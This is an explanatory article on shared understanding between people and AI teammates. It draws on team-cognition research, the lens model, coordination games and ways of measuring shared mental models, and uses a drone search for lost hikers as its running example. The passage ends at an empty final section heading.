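# Shared understanding and shared action in human-AI teams

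## What do people and AI teammates have to agree on?

In research on teams, shared understanding is the extent to which teammates hold compatible ideas about their task, their circumstances and one another. Psychologists began studying it around 1990, mostly in military units and airline crews. Researchers now apply the idea to human-AI teams, in which at least one person and one AI system must coordinate to finish a task.

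Suppose a person and an AI system direct a drone in a search for hikers lost in the mountains. They have the same priorities, with finding the hikers well ahead of getting the drone back, but they choose different routes. The person wants to fly along the ridge because she expects lost hikers to climb in search of a phone signal. The AI system chooses the valley because its weather data show gusts on the ridge that could bring the drone down early in the search.

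### Priorities, situation and action

Teammates agree on priorities when they give the same relative weight to the same goals and considerations. They can share goals without agreeing on priorities. For example, two searchers may both want to find the hikers and get the drone back, but disagree about how much risk to the drone is acceptable for a better chance of finding someone.

Teammates agree on the situation when they hold the same beliefs about the current state of the world and the results of each action. The search team lacks this agreement because the person has not seen the wind data and the AI system has no information about where lost hikers tend to go.

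Teammates agree on action when they choose the same action or actions that fit together. Fitting together matters more, because teammates seldom do the same thing. For example, a drone and a person agree on action if the drone covers the valley while the person sends a ground party up the ridge.

Agreement on priorities and agreement on action can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations.

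| | Agreement on action | Disagreement on action |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement on priorities** | Both put the hikers first and both have the wind data. Both choose the valley. | Both put the hikers first, but only the AI system has the wind data. The person chooses the ridge and the AI system the valley. |
| **Disagreement on priorities** | The person puts the hikers first and the AI system puts the drone first. The valley is the likeliest place for the hikers and also the most sheltered, so both choose it. | The person puts the hikers first and the AI system puts the drone first. The hikers are probably on the windy ridge, so the person chooses the ridge and the AI system the valley. |

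A team that agrees on actions but not on priorities appears to work well. Its flight log would match that of a team that agreed on everything, until a day when the hikers were somewhere dangerous. Human groups run the same risk. In a chapter of *Decision Making in Action*, edited by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), Orasanu and Salas describe the "Abilene paradox", in which members assume that they know one another's goals and act without checking.

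Writers on shared understanding do not always distinguish it from action. *On the Same Page* (Liang and Banks, 2025) collects several rival definitions. One is an overlap of concepts among the members of a group. Another is the ability of several agents to coordinate their behaviour in pursuit of common goals. If shared understanding is the ability to coordinate, no team could have one without the other, so investigating whether a team can requires defining them separately.

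Users of AI seem to make a similar distinction. Liang and Banks asked 162 people how they and ChatGPT had understood a past exchange alike or differently, and sorted the replies into themes. One theme, which they call "aligned operation", has separate parts for goals, perspectives and approaches. These are fairly close to priorities, situation and action, though the replies describe only users' impressions of the exchange.

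*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) uses "understanding" to mean the representations that an AI agent maintains and the actions it produces, without implying humanlike comprehension.

### The basic terms

A mental model is organised knowledge that someone uses to explain and predict how something works. It is stored in long-term memory and simplifies the thing it represents. It can be partly wrong and still work well enough. For example, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described people who clear a calculator many more times than they need to.

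A shared mental model is the overlap or compatibility of teammates' mental models of the task and of each other. Researchers usually divide it into taskwork, which covers procedures, equipment and likely contingencies, and teamwork, which covers roles, skills and ways of communicating. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas argue in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness* that compatibility matters more than overlap. In their example, a fighter pilot doesn't need to know in detail how the navigator's radar works, but should know when the radar cannot supply something the navigator needs.

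Situation awareness is a person's understanding of the current facts, what they mean and what will happen next. Teammates have shared situation awareness when they share this understanding of the facts they need for their work. A mental model lasts from one flight to the next, but situation awareness can be lost within minutes. The crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 lost it in December 1972, when they were preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear light and nobody noticed that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades.

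In machine learning, a reward function is a rule that scores states or outcomes by weighting their features. For the drone, it might add a large amount for each hiker found and subtract a smaller amount for a lost aircraft. These weights give finding a hiker priority over keeping the aircraft.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as which way to fly given the wind, the battery and the ground already covered. In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy that scores highly under its reward function. Researchers can therefore compare a person with an agent on both the features and weights in their reward functions (feature alignment) and the behaviour that follows from them (policy alignment).

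### Crews that coordinate with little talk

The idea of a shared mental model began as a way to explain why members of expert teams often gave one another information and help before anyone asked. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) note that teams in medicine and the military rely on this because their work is fast and each member's part depends on the others'.

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse gave the explanation its standard form in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making* (1993), which was part of their work on team training. Members who have similar models of the task and of each other can predict what a teammate is about to do or need without asking. Stout and colleagues describe the steps for a team that has no time to confer. Its members read the same cues in the same way, assess the situation in compatible ways, form expectations about each other's behaviour, and take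 the actions their teammates expect.

Orasanu and Salas give the example of a children's baseball team. At the start of the season, the coach and players talked at length and spelled everything out. By the end, when the team was winning, they used brief, cryptic phrases that worked more like signals. Orasanu and Salas also cite a laboratory simulation of military command by Kleinman and Serfaty. As the pace rose from low to moderate, participants talked more to coordinate. When the workload became high, they talked less, and nearly all the resources they passed to each other were unrequested.

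Judith Orasanu, then at the US Army Research Institute, came to the idea of shared mental models through recordings of airline crews in flight simulators. In her abstract for *A New Look at Decision Making*, a symposium by Chipman, Klein and Swets (1990), she proposed that effective crews develop these models and use language to support their joint thinking, which should reduce their mental load when the work becomes heavy.

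Her evidence came from transcripts of ten two-person crews, each of which met bad weather at its destination and then a hydraulic failure. Effective and ineffective crews spoke about equally often, but captains of effective crews stated more plans and used quiet periods to prepare for trouble. Crews that relied on unspoken coordination were overwhelmed. All the crews eventually decided to abandon the landing and divert to the same alternate airport, but some made far more errors in procedure and aircraft control than others.

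So a good crew seems able to work quietly because its members talked earlier. In the two-person crews in *Team Cognition in the Cockpit* (Orasanu and Fischer, 1992), the captains who did best gave fewer commands after the hydraulic failure than before it. Orasanu and Fischer add that professional crews already know a great deal about the aircraft and each other, yet still have accidents. They conclude that a crew also needs a common model of the current problem, including the goal, what the cues mean and what each member will do.

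These studies suggested the theory more than they tested it. Stout and colleagues point out that Orasanu, and Kleinman and Serfaty, used shared mental models after the fact to explain what they had observed. Neither study measured team members' mental models, and a crew that communicates well in an emergency may have strengths other than a shared model.

### A person and an AI system that model each other

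Some researchers doubt that an AI system belongs in a team. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers terms such as "supertool" because he thinks "teammate" raises expectations that designers cannot meet and obscures the fact that people should stay in control. The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) discusses his argument but keeps the word "team". By its definition, an AI system can be a team member if it has some autonomy and if its work and the other members' work depend on each other, which is not true of a helmet or a map. Team members need not have equal authority or responsibility.

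*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews et al., 2023) applies the older theory to such teams. It begins with the smallest case, with one person, one AI system, their shared task environment, and a researcher, who represents anyone who designs or builds the system. The person and the AI system each have a model of the task and a model of the other. These models draw on prior knowledge, the task environment, whatever the designer supplies, and interaction with the teammate. As the two work together and resolve conflicts, their models converge until they yield equivalent predictions about the task and about each other. The parts that yield those equivalent predictions make up the shared mental model. In a larger team, the same relations hold for each pair of members with common responsibilities.

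In the mountain search, the AI system's model of the person might include her habit of trying high ground first. Her model of the AI system might include its use of live weather data. Each could then predict the other's route, but they would still disagree about which one to fly. Predicting a teammate's choice helps with coordination, but it isn't the same as agreeing on what to do.

The two sides of the model are also less alike than the scheme suggests. A person brings skills and habits from the rest of her life, whereas an AI system may have only what its designers gave it. Andrews and colleagues observe that a system built for one specific task generally has no model of its users, so designers have to add one. If the designers have fixed the system's behaviour in advance, only the person can adapt, so her expectations of the system need to be accurate. When Andrews and colleagues wrote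 their review, no study had measured the mental models of both the human and the AI members of a team.

More recent agents can search shared files, follow written specifications and act on stored plans. Lindley and colleagues argue that this access does not guarantee a shared basis for action, because a plan can stay on file after the circumstances that justified it have changed. They also find that often the person learns about the AI system through explanations, but the system keeps no model of the person.

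### What teammates know and what they care about

Most of this research measures knowledge of the task and the team, using methods from questionnaires to concept maps. In a 1952 study that Stout and colleagues count among the forerunners, B-29 bomber crew members took a multiple-choice exam on the duties of seven fellow crew members. In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu and colleagues (2000) had pairs of undergraduates fly simulated combat missions and compared how each partner related concepts about the task and about the team. Andrews and colleagues list similar sample questions, such as whether a teammate is capable of something or how fast the vehicle may go. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, adds questions about how the AI system works and what each party is good at.

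None of these questions would reveal that one searcher puts the hikers first and the other puts the drone first. Stout and colleagues do include task and team goals in the knowledge that members should share, but two people can name the same goals and weight them quite differently.

Some research does consider values and priorities. Orasanu and Salas mention that Kleinman's group had begun to study the effects of differing values and priorities in its command simulation. Liang and Banks review research on perceived shared understanding among people, some of which counts agreement about what is important as a component. Andrews and colleagues discuss inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's reward function from her behaviour. This comes close to inferring her priorities, but they treat it as a way to build models into an AI system, not as a test of whether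 the person and the system agree.

One likely reason for the neglect is that the usual definitions of a team already assume shared goals. Orasanu and Salas list "common valued goals" among the characteristics of a team, though they concede that members may bring different agendas and motives to the work. The assumption is fairly safe in an airliner, because the pilots have similar training, work for the same company and face the same physical risks. The weight an AI system gives each goal comes from its designers and its training, and the person directing the drone has no such reason to assume that it matches her own.

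## Why can teammates with the same priorities choose different actions?

An AI system directing a drone can give every goal the same weight as its human teammate does and still choose a different action. The two may expect different results from the same action, or one of them may apply the weights inconsistently from one decision to the next. There may also be several equally good plans, so that neither can predict which one the other will follow.

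In the 1960s, psychologists began to study disagreements between people who share a goal. Most research on conflict at the time dealt with people competing for something only one of them could have. Wharton (1966), in *Compromise, Learning and Cognitive Change as a Function of Induced Cognitive Conflict*, takes three conditions for conflict without competition from the psychologist Leon Rappoport: the people share a goal, face uncertainty, and think about the problem differently. Without uncertainty, only one of their views would seem plausible.

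### Different beliefs about the options

The search team must choose between sites A and B. Both teammates give finding people a weight of 0.7 and the drone's safety a weight of 0.3. They score a site by multiplying each weight by the chance of that outcome and adding the results. They agree on everything about site B and on the chance of finding people at site A. But the person remembers strong gusts at A and puts the drone's chance of coming back at 0.5, while the AI system has a newer forecast and puts it at 0.9.

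| | Chance of finding people | Chance that the drone returns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, on the person's beliefs | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57 |
| Site A, on the AI system's forecast | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.42 + 0.27 = 0.69 |
| Site B, for both | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.315 + 0.27 = 0.585 |

The person picks B by a narrow margin, while the AI system picks A. If she put the drone's chance at A above 0.55, she would pick A too. For example, if her estimate were 0.6 and the AI system's forecast were 0.9, they would still make the same choice. A difference in belief leads to different choices only when it is large enough to change which option ranks higher.

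Suppose the AI system tries to learn the person's priorities from her choice of site B, and assumes that she has the same forecast as it does. Under that forecast, site A offers a better chance of finding people and is just as safe, so nobody who wanted to find people would choose B. The system would have to treat her choice as a mistake or infer that she cares about something else. Her actual priorities explain the choice once her belief about the wind is included.

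Most methods for learning a reward function from human feedback assume that the person and the learning system have the same model of how actions lead to outcomes. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, describe earlier work by Gong and Zhang in which ignoring a person's mistaken beliefs could lead a system to infer the opposite of what she wanted. Dandekar and colleagues had shown that people's choices between two behaviours depend on what they believe the agent can do. According to Shaheen and colleagues, however, nobody had tested whether feedback follows people's beliefs about the environment in tasks that require a series of decisions. They tested this in a randomised experiment with 211 participants, nearly all from Arizona State University.

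Participants helped to plan routes for a character called Elfie the Elf, who had to cross a grid to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. The best route was short and passed close to the holes if the ground was firm, but went the long way round if it was slippery, when every tile beside a hole carried a one-in-three chance of slipping. Shaheen and colleagues computed both routes for each of 20 maps from the same reward function, so the routes differed only because of the ground. The function gave 10 points for the cookie and took away 1 for each step and 100 for a fall.

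Each participant saw a landscape of either grass or ice, rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes, and drew some routes. Each then received a randomly assigned message saying either that the ground was stable and the edges completely safe, or that the ground was extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Participants rated the danger again and gave feedback by choosing between pairs of routes, dragging points on a proposed route to correct it, and placing obstacles that forced Elfie to replan. Elfie never walked any of these routes, so participants couldn't learn from the result whether the ground was slippery.

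Participants who read that the ground was stable rated the danger lower, by 1.33 standard deviations on grass and 0.92 on ice. Those who rated the danger lower gave feedback that favoured the shorter, riskier routes. Multiplying these two effects gives the part of the message's effect on feedback that passed through belief, which was 0.59 standard deviations on grass (95% interval 0.29 to 0.92) and 0.33 on ice (0.15 to 0.55). The pattern did not detectably depend on the kind of feedback, so a designer could not avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

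The message also changed feedback in ways that the danger rating did not capture, by about 0.48 standard deviations on grass and 0.66 on ice. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted, although the messages described the ground and gave no advice about routes. Shaheen and colleagues randomised the message, not the belief, so the estimated effect of belief on feedback depends on statistical adjustment. But feedback changed even though the messages contained nothing about what to value. The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory, where people are rarely told so bluntly that something is safe or dangerous.

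Experience does not always correct a mistaken belief. Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious user may stop an agent from ever trying the action that would prove her wrong. If she always sends the drone to site B, she will learn nothing new about the wind at site A.

### The same weights, applied unevenly

In the example above, the person scores site B only 0.015 higher than site A. If she weighted finding people at 0.73 and the drone at 0.27 on another day, site A would score 0.573 and site B 0.5715, and she would choose A. She would hardly call this a change in her priorities, and might not notice it.

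Social judgment theory, which the psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleagues developed from the work of Egon Brunswik, has an equation for disagreements of this kind. It is based on Brunswik's "lens model", in which a person judges something she cannot observe directly from several cues, none of them fully reliable. For example, a searcher might judge how promising a site is from its height, its distance from the trail and its phone signal strength. Regressing her judgments on these cues estimates the weight she gives each one and shows how closely fixed weights reproduce her judgments.

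Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, give the equation for two judges who see the same cases:

r = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²)

- **r** is the agreement between the judges, measured as the correlation between their judgments.
- **R₁** and **R₂** are the judges' consistency. Each is the correlation between a judge's actual judgments and the ones that her estimated weights predict. A judge who always applied the same weights in the same way would have an R of 1.
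- **G** is the similarity of the two weightings, measured as the correlation between the two sets of predicted judgments.
- **C** is the correlation between what is left of each judge's judgments after subtracting the predictions.

The equation comes from splitting each judgment into a predicted part and a remainder. If the judgments are scaled to a variance of 1, the predicted part has variance R² and the remainder has variance 1 − R². Each remainder is uncorrelated with the cues in its regression, so if both regressions use the same cues, one judge's remainder is also uncorrelated with the other's predictions. The judges can then agree only through their predicted parts, which gives the first term, or through their remainders, which gives the second.

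If two judges have identical weightings (G = 1), a consistency of 0.8 each, and unrelated remainders (C = 0), their agreement is 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Two other judges with less similar weightings (G = 0.8) but a consistency of 0.95 each agree more closely, at 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.72. Researchers in Hammond's tradition use the term "false disagreement" for cases where people agree in principle but disagree in practice.

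Many AI systems give the same output whenever they receive the same input. If such a system applied fixed weights, its consistency (R) would be 1. If its human teammate had the same weights but a consistency of 0.8, their agreement would be 0.8, and changing the system's weights could not raise it.

A low R can come from a consistent rule as well as from carelessness. Suppose a searcher ignores the phone signal unless the site is near a trail. Even if she always applies this rule, a simple weighted sum will predict her judgments badly. If her teammate follows the same rule, the similarity will show up in C. Dhami and Olsson warn that C is hard to interpret because it can reflect several things, including similarities that the regression missed. Their warning is quite relevant to neural networks, whose judgments can be perfectly repeatable but very far from a weighted sum.

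### Do people still disagree once their weights converge?

Hammond argued in 1965 that some conflicts arise only because people think differently, not because their motives or values clash. In the experiment he designed to create such conflicts, the researcher first trains two people separately on a judgment task, teaching each to rely on different cues. The two then work together on new problems, unaware that their training differed. For each problem, they judge alone, tell each other their answers, and discuss them until they agree on a joint answer. Each then makes a second judgment in private, because people can accept a joint answer without changing their minds. The researcher then reveals the correct answer, if there is one.

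The tasks were simplified versions of public questions. In a study by Todd, Hammond and Wilkins, participants estimated how democratic a country's institutions were from how free its elections were and how much control the state had over individuals. Wharton used a task developed by Rappoport, in which participants rated racial integration in 20 communities on a nine-point scale from the levels of integration in education, housing and jobs. The researchers had invented the correct answers, which closely followed integration in jobs (a validity of 0.91) and were only weakly related, if at all, to integration in education (0.01) or housing (−0.16).

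Wharton also tested how people settle a disagreement. Each of 60 students worked with a partner who was secretly assisting the experimenter. On 12 of the 20 communities, this partner disagreed by two, three or four points and stated the conflicting answer either once or twice before giving way. Both the size of the disagreement and whether the partner repeated the answer affected whether the pair compromised.

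From 1969, Berndt Brehmer and his colleagues used Hammond's design to follow disagreements over time. According to Dhami and Olsson's review, pairs' weightings grew more alike as they worked together, but they disagreed nearly as much as before because their judgments had become less consistent. People gave up their old way of judging faster than they took up a new one. This happened even when they wanted to agree and already agreed in principle.

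The two changes can cancel out. Suppose a pair begins with quite different weightings (G = 0.5), and each member has a consistency of 0.95. With C at zero, their agreement is 0.45. Later their weightings are nearly the same (G = 0.9), but each member's consistency has dropped to 0.7, so their agreement is 0.44. Anyone who looked only at their answers would conclude that they had learned nothing from each other.

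Agreement also depends on the task. When the cues were poor guides to the right answer, Brehmer's pairs agreed less, again because their judgments were inconsistent and not because their weights differed systematically. Searching for lost hikers is presumably such a task. When the cues were correlated, pairs agreed more even though their weightings had converged less. For example, if high places also have the best phone signal, a searcher who goes by height and one who goes by signal will often favour the same site.

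These experiments are only indirect evidence about priorities. Brehmer's participants were weighing evidence about a fact, so they converged on something closer to a shared reading of the situation than to shared values. The equation works equally well for judgments of how good an option is, with goals in place of cues, and it would be surprising if people weighed goals much more steadily than they weigh evidence. The research is also old, and Dhami and Olsson found that lens-model studies of conflict declined sharply after 1976.

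In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) have since applied the lens model to people and AI systems. For example, a person and an AI system may both check a suspicious email for spelling errors, a missing signature and a false sender address, but give the spelling errors different weights. In their own research, participants decided whether a human figure was a security threat, using cues they could see and cues that a human or AI partner reported from sensors. Participants weighed the cues fairly rationally on the whole, but they gave some cues, including signs of aggression, less weight when the partner reported them than when they saw them directly.

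### Several plans that are equally good

Now suppose that the person and the AI system have the same weights and beliefs, and are perfectly consistent. The hikers are equally likely to be on the ridge or in the valley. The person leads a ground party, the AI system flies the drone, and they have lost radio contact. Each can search one area thoroughly before dark. The table gives the chance that the team finds the hikers, and both teammates care only about raising that chance.

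| | Drone searches the ridge | Drone searches the valley |
|---|---|---|
| **Ground party searches the ridge** | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Ground party searches the valley** | 1 | 0.5 |

Game theorists call this a coordination game. Two plans tie for best, since the shared goal requires the team to split up and either way of dividing the ridge and the valley works equally well. The person should climb if she expects the drone in the valley and stay low if she expects it on the ridge. The AI system's best choice likewise depends on what it predicts she will do. Each can model the other's reasoning in full detail and still find no reason to prefer either plan.

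Thinking alike doesn't help here. Suppose both follow the same reasoning, and each independently chooses the ridge with probability p. They split up with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. Their chance of finding the hikers is therefore at most 0.75, which they reach when p = 0.5. If their reasoning always leads to the same choice, they search the same area and the chance falls to 0.5.

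Teammates need something that gives them different roles, and a convention such as "the drone takes the high ground" is enough. In the philosopher David Lewis's account, a convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, and that they want to follow as long as others do. The opposite rule would have worked as well, just as driving on the left works as well as driving on the right. The convention lets each teammate anticipate what the other will do, without adding information about where the hikers are or changing anyone's priorities. The shared goal is then enough for each to choose an action. A ground party that expects the drone to search the ridge has good reason to search the valley.

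People can sometimes coordinate without a convention because one option stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if they hadn't agreed on a place, and a majority chose Grand Central Station. His respondents lived in New Haven, and trains from there arrive at Grand Central, so their choice probably depended partly on where they lived. An AI system with different training data might choose a different place.

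This problem can also arise when one plan is better than the other. Suppose the drone works better over open ground, so the team has a 0.95 chance of success with the drone on the ridge and the person in the valley, and a 0.8 chance with their positions swapped. Both teammates know this. But the drone flew the valley yesterday, and the person expects it to do so again. She should then climb, because joining the drone in the valley would give the team only a 0.5 chance. If the AI system predicts that she will climb, its best choice is the valley, and the team follows the worse plan. This can happen even though both teammates rank the whole plans in the same order, because each controls only one part of a plan.

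Conventions also fail with people who have not learned them. An agent that has practised with one partner may have habits that the next partner does not understand. Researchers have studied this problem in the games Hanabi and Overcooked.

### Information, consistency or a convention

When the person and the AI system choose differently, the team cannot tell why from the choices alone. Comparing the chances that each assigns to the same outcomes would show whether their beliefs differ. Giving the person the same case twice would show how consistent she is. If each teammate's action belongs to a plan that both would have accepted, they probably have a coordination problem. In practice, people often skip these checks. Matthews and colleagues note that operators of automated systems commonly respond to a disagreement by ignoring the system and relying on their own judgment, which wastes any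 useful information the system had.

Teammates with different beliefs may benefit more from information about the world than from information about each other. Bass, Baumgart and Shepley (2013, *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*) had 32 participants judge the probability of a conflict between aircraft. Participants first judged alone, then revised their answer after seeing the judgment of an automated system that used noisy sensor data. Some were also told about the noise, some about how the system reached its judgments, and some about both. Those who learned about the noise made more accurate final judgments than those who saw only the system's answer. Information about the system's method did not clearly help.

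Much of the improvement in that study came from participants deferring to the system. Their unaided judgments correlated at 0.49 with the true probabilities, and their final judgments at 0.91, close to the system's own 0.94. But the final judgments correlated at 0.93 with the system's answers and only 0.49 with the participants' own first answers. Deferring helped because the system was nearly always right. With a worse system, participants would have adopted more errors.

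The participants were also poor at noticing disagreement. When Bass and colleagues asked them to predict the system's judgments, their predictions were very close to their own judgments, with a correlation of 0.90, but the actual correlation between their judgments and the system's was 0.56. People who assume that a teammate agrees with them have no reason to ask what it knows, so the AI system may have to point out the difference first. For the choice between sites A and B, it would only need to show the person the drone's chance of returning from A.

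A person whose weights vary from day to day needs to see those weights, and a better forecast would help her little. Psychologists call showing people their weights "cognitive feedback". Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe it as much more effective than outcome feedback when people are learning a task with many cues, and say it has helped people resolve disagreements. Hammond and Brehmer built a computer program for this purpose, called POLICY, which let two people display, compare and change their weights, and see how each change affected their disagreement.

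Matthews and colleagues suggest using cognitive feedback between people and AI systems. They describe their theory as preliminary and expect the method to suit technical disagreements better than ones in which the person sees the AI system as an unsupportive colleague. A team could go further and have software apply the agreed weights to every case. This would make both teammates perfectly consistent, but the software would ignore anything the person noticed that was not on the list of cues.

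Neither remedy would help the ground party and the drone, because they already have the same information and apply the same weights. They need to agree on a rule before they lose contact. The airline captains who used quiet periods to state their plans may have been giving their crews something similar. If the radio still works, a single message that the drone is taking the ridge is enough, unless the ground party has just announced that it is taking the ridge too. Then they need a second rule for who gives way.

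## How is shared understanding measured?

Researchers cannot see a mental model directly, so they get each teammate to reveal part of it and compare the results. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) divides measurement into three steps: eliciting the content of each member's model, representing how that content fits together, and comparing the members' models. Researchers can choose among several methods at each step, and their choice can determine whether two people appear to agree.

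### Eliciting each member's model

Most methods begin with a task analysis, in which researchers study the job and list the concepts that matter for it. For the drone search, these might include wind, battery, altitude and route.

In similarity ratings, each member rates how every pair of concepts is related. *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (Van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a scale from −4 to 4. A rating of −4 means that a high degree of one concept requires a low degree of the other, and 4 means that it requires a high degree. Rating every pair takes patience, because 10 concepts make 45 pairs and 20 make 190.

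Other methods require less from team members. In a concept map, members arrange concepts that the researcher supplies, often in the order in which things should happen. In a card sort, they group cards describing incidents into piles that make sense to them. In cognitive mapping, the researcher supplies no concepts and works from what members say or write, which limits the researcher's influence on the content. Someone still has to decide whether different terms, such as "gusts" and "bad air", refer to the same concept.

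Questionnaires are the quickest method. Members rate one statement at a time, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so their answers don't show how they connect ideas. Two searchers may both strongly agree that wind matters, one because it drains the drone's battery and the other because it could blow the drone into a cliff. About half the studies that DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus reviewed did not try to represent such connections.

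### Representing its structure

The Pathfinder algorithm turns similarity ratings into a network. It first links every pair of concepts, with longer links between less related concepts. It then deletes any link if there is a shorter route through other concepts. In a common setting, the length of a route is the length of its longest link.

Suppose the person directing the drone and the AI system have rated three concepts, and that a higher number means less related.

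| | Wind and battery | Battery and route | Wind and route |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **AI system** | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Pathfinder deletes the link between wind and route from the person's network, because each step of the path through battery has a length of only 1. Her network then connects wind to route only through battery. Pathfinder deletes the link between wind and battery from the AI system's network instead, which leaves wind linked directly to route.

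Multidimensional scaling turns the same ratings into a map, with each concept as a point, usually in two or three dimensions, and the distances between points matching the ratings as closely as possible. The map makes clusters of related concepts easy to see, but it has no links to compare one by one.

### Comparing the members

Pathfinder's own index of similarity, C, divides the number of neighbours a concept has in both networks by the number it has in at least one, then averages these fractions across concepts. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical networks. In the example, wind has no shared neighbours and scores 0. Battery and route each have one shared neighbour out of two and score 0.5, so C is 0.33.

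The QAP (quadratic assignment procedure) correlation compares the two sets of ratings directly, without using the network. To test whether the result could be due to chance, a computer shuffles the concept labels in one set many times and recalculates the correlation each time. For the ratings 1, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 1, the correlation is −0.5, meaning that the two sets tend to run in opposite directions, even though the network-based index shows some overlap between them.

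Researchers who use questionnaires often report within-group agreement, r_wg. For a single item, the formula is:

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

- **s²** is the variance of the members' ratings of the item.
- **σ²** is the variance that random answers would produce if every answer were equally likely. On a seven-point scale it is (7² − 1)/12 = 4.

Identical ratings give an r_wg of 1, and ratings that vary as much as random answers give 0. Euclidean distance, an even simpler measure, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two members' ratings. It is 0 when the ratings are identical and grows as they diverge.

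Some of these indices depend on the pattern of the ratings, and others depend on their level. Suppose two searchers rate how likely the hikers are to be in each of four areas, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Searcher 1 | Searcher 2 | Correlation | r_wg for each area | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 2, 1 | −1 | 0.875 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | +1 | −0.125, usually reported as 0 | 6 |

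The first pair of searchers never differ by more than a point, so they agree closely as measured by r_wg and distance. But they rank the areas in opposite orders, and their correlation is -1. The second pair rank the areas identically and have a perfect correlation, but their ratings are three points apart on every area.

The better index depends on what the team has to decide. If the drone can search only one area, the first pair will choose different areas, while the second pair will both choose the fourth. If the team must decide whether to search these areas at all, the first pair will probably agree that none looks promising. The second pair may disagree about how long to keep looking, because one of them thinks the fourth area is a toss-up and the other is nearly certain. A single similarity score doesn't show this difference. The choice of index also changes how strongly similarity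 correlates with teamwork and performance.

### Similarity and accuracy

All these indices compare teammates with each other, so they don't measure accuracy. Two searchers who both believe that lost hikers always walk downhill have similar models, but both may be wrong. To measure accuracy, researchers compare each teammate's answers with an expert's answers or with the truth.

If the person's ratings and the AI system's ratings are both accurate, meaning close to the expert's, they must also be fairly similar to each other. For example, if each is at a distance of 1 from the expert's ratings, they can be at most 2 apart. But similar ratings aren't necessarily accurate, because two teammates could give identical ratings that are any distance from the expert's.

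Using one expert as the standard also assumes that everyone should have the same model, which works less well for teammates with different roles.

### Testing what teammates know at a given moment

Similarity ratings are meant to capture lasting knowledge, but researchers need to measure situation awareness during a task. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the late 1980s.

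A researcher freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks about the current facts, what they mean and what will happen next. A drone operator, for example, might have to give the aircraft's altitude, say whether the battery is low enough to matter, and predict where the drone will be in five minutes. The researcher then scores the answers against the simulator's records.

The National Academies report considers such objective tests an advantage over research on shared mental models, which are harder to measure objectively. It also distinguishes shared situation awareness from team situation awareness, which means that each member knows what their own job requires. A team whose members' jobs barely overlap can have team situation awareness with little shared situation awareness. Researchers should therefore compare teammates' answers only on facts that both need.

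Two teammates may both be right about those facts, only one may be right, or both may be wrong, either in the same way or in different ways. If they are wrong in the same way, comparing them only with each other would make them look perfectly aligned.

The drawbacks of freezing are that it interrupts the work, requires a simulator that records the true state, and depends on memory. An operator who never memorises the altitude because it is always on her display would score badly, even though she can find it in a second.

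### Asking teammates whether they agree

It is much easier to ask people whether they share an understanding. The scale by van Rensburg and colleagues has 20 statements about equipment, procedures, interaction, members' skills and time, each beginning with "Team members have a similar understanding about". Because the statements don't mention any particular job, researchers can use the same scale with surgeons and software developers.

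The scale came from a large pool of earlier questionnaires and similarity ratings. When 287 people rated their own teams on 56 candidate statements, the statements about procedures and the statements about time tended to cluster together, although theorists had treated the two topics as separate. Van Rensburg and colleagues concluded that the usual definition of the time dimension was too close to the definition of the procedures dimension, so they rewrote the time definition.

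A high score shows only that members believe they agree, because nobody has compared their models. Van Rensburg and colleagues warn that such scales can falsely indicate sharing. For example, participants in Bass and colleagues' aircraft-conflict experiment overestimated how closely the automated system's judgments matched their own, so they would probably have rated their understanding as well shared.

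Self-reports can also measure shared understanding of priorities. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents 13 statements in two groups. "Value understanding" covers whether an AI system seems to grasp what matters to the user, for example whether it "knows why I prefer a certain action". "Value manifestation" covers whether its actions and their results fit what the user wanted. Hegemann and colleagues point out that users may feel understood and still reject what the system does.

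In a test of the scale, 658 people saw either a good or a bad version of an AI system's behaviour. Some watched a self-driving car make a careful or a risky left turn. The careful car scored 0.81 standard deviations higher on manifestation but only 0.24 higher on understanding. Others read a chat with a travel agent that had to plan a budget trip to London. The bad version planned a trip to London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The good version scored 0.96 standard deviations higher on manifestation and 0.45 higher on understanding.

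The travel example also shows a weakness of the scale. Choosing the wrong London is a mistake about the situation, while ignoring the budget is closer to a difference in priorities, but a designer can't tell from a low score which of the two annoyed the user. Participants also judged these systems without working with them.

### Reading out an AI system's model

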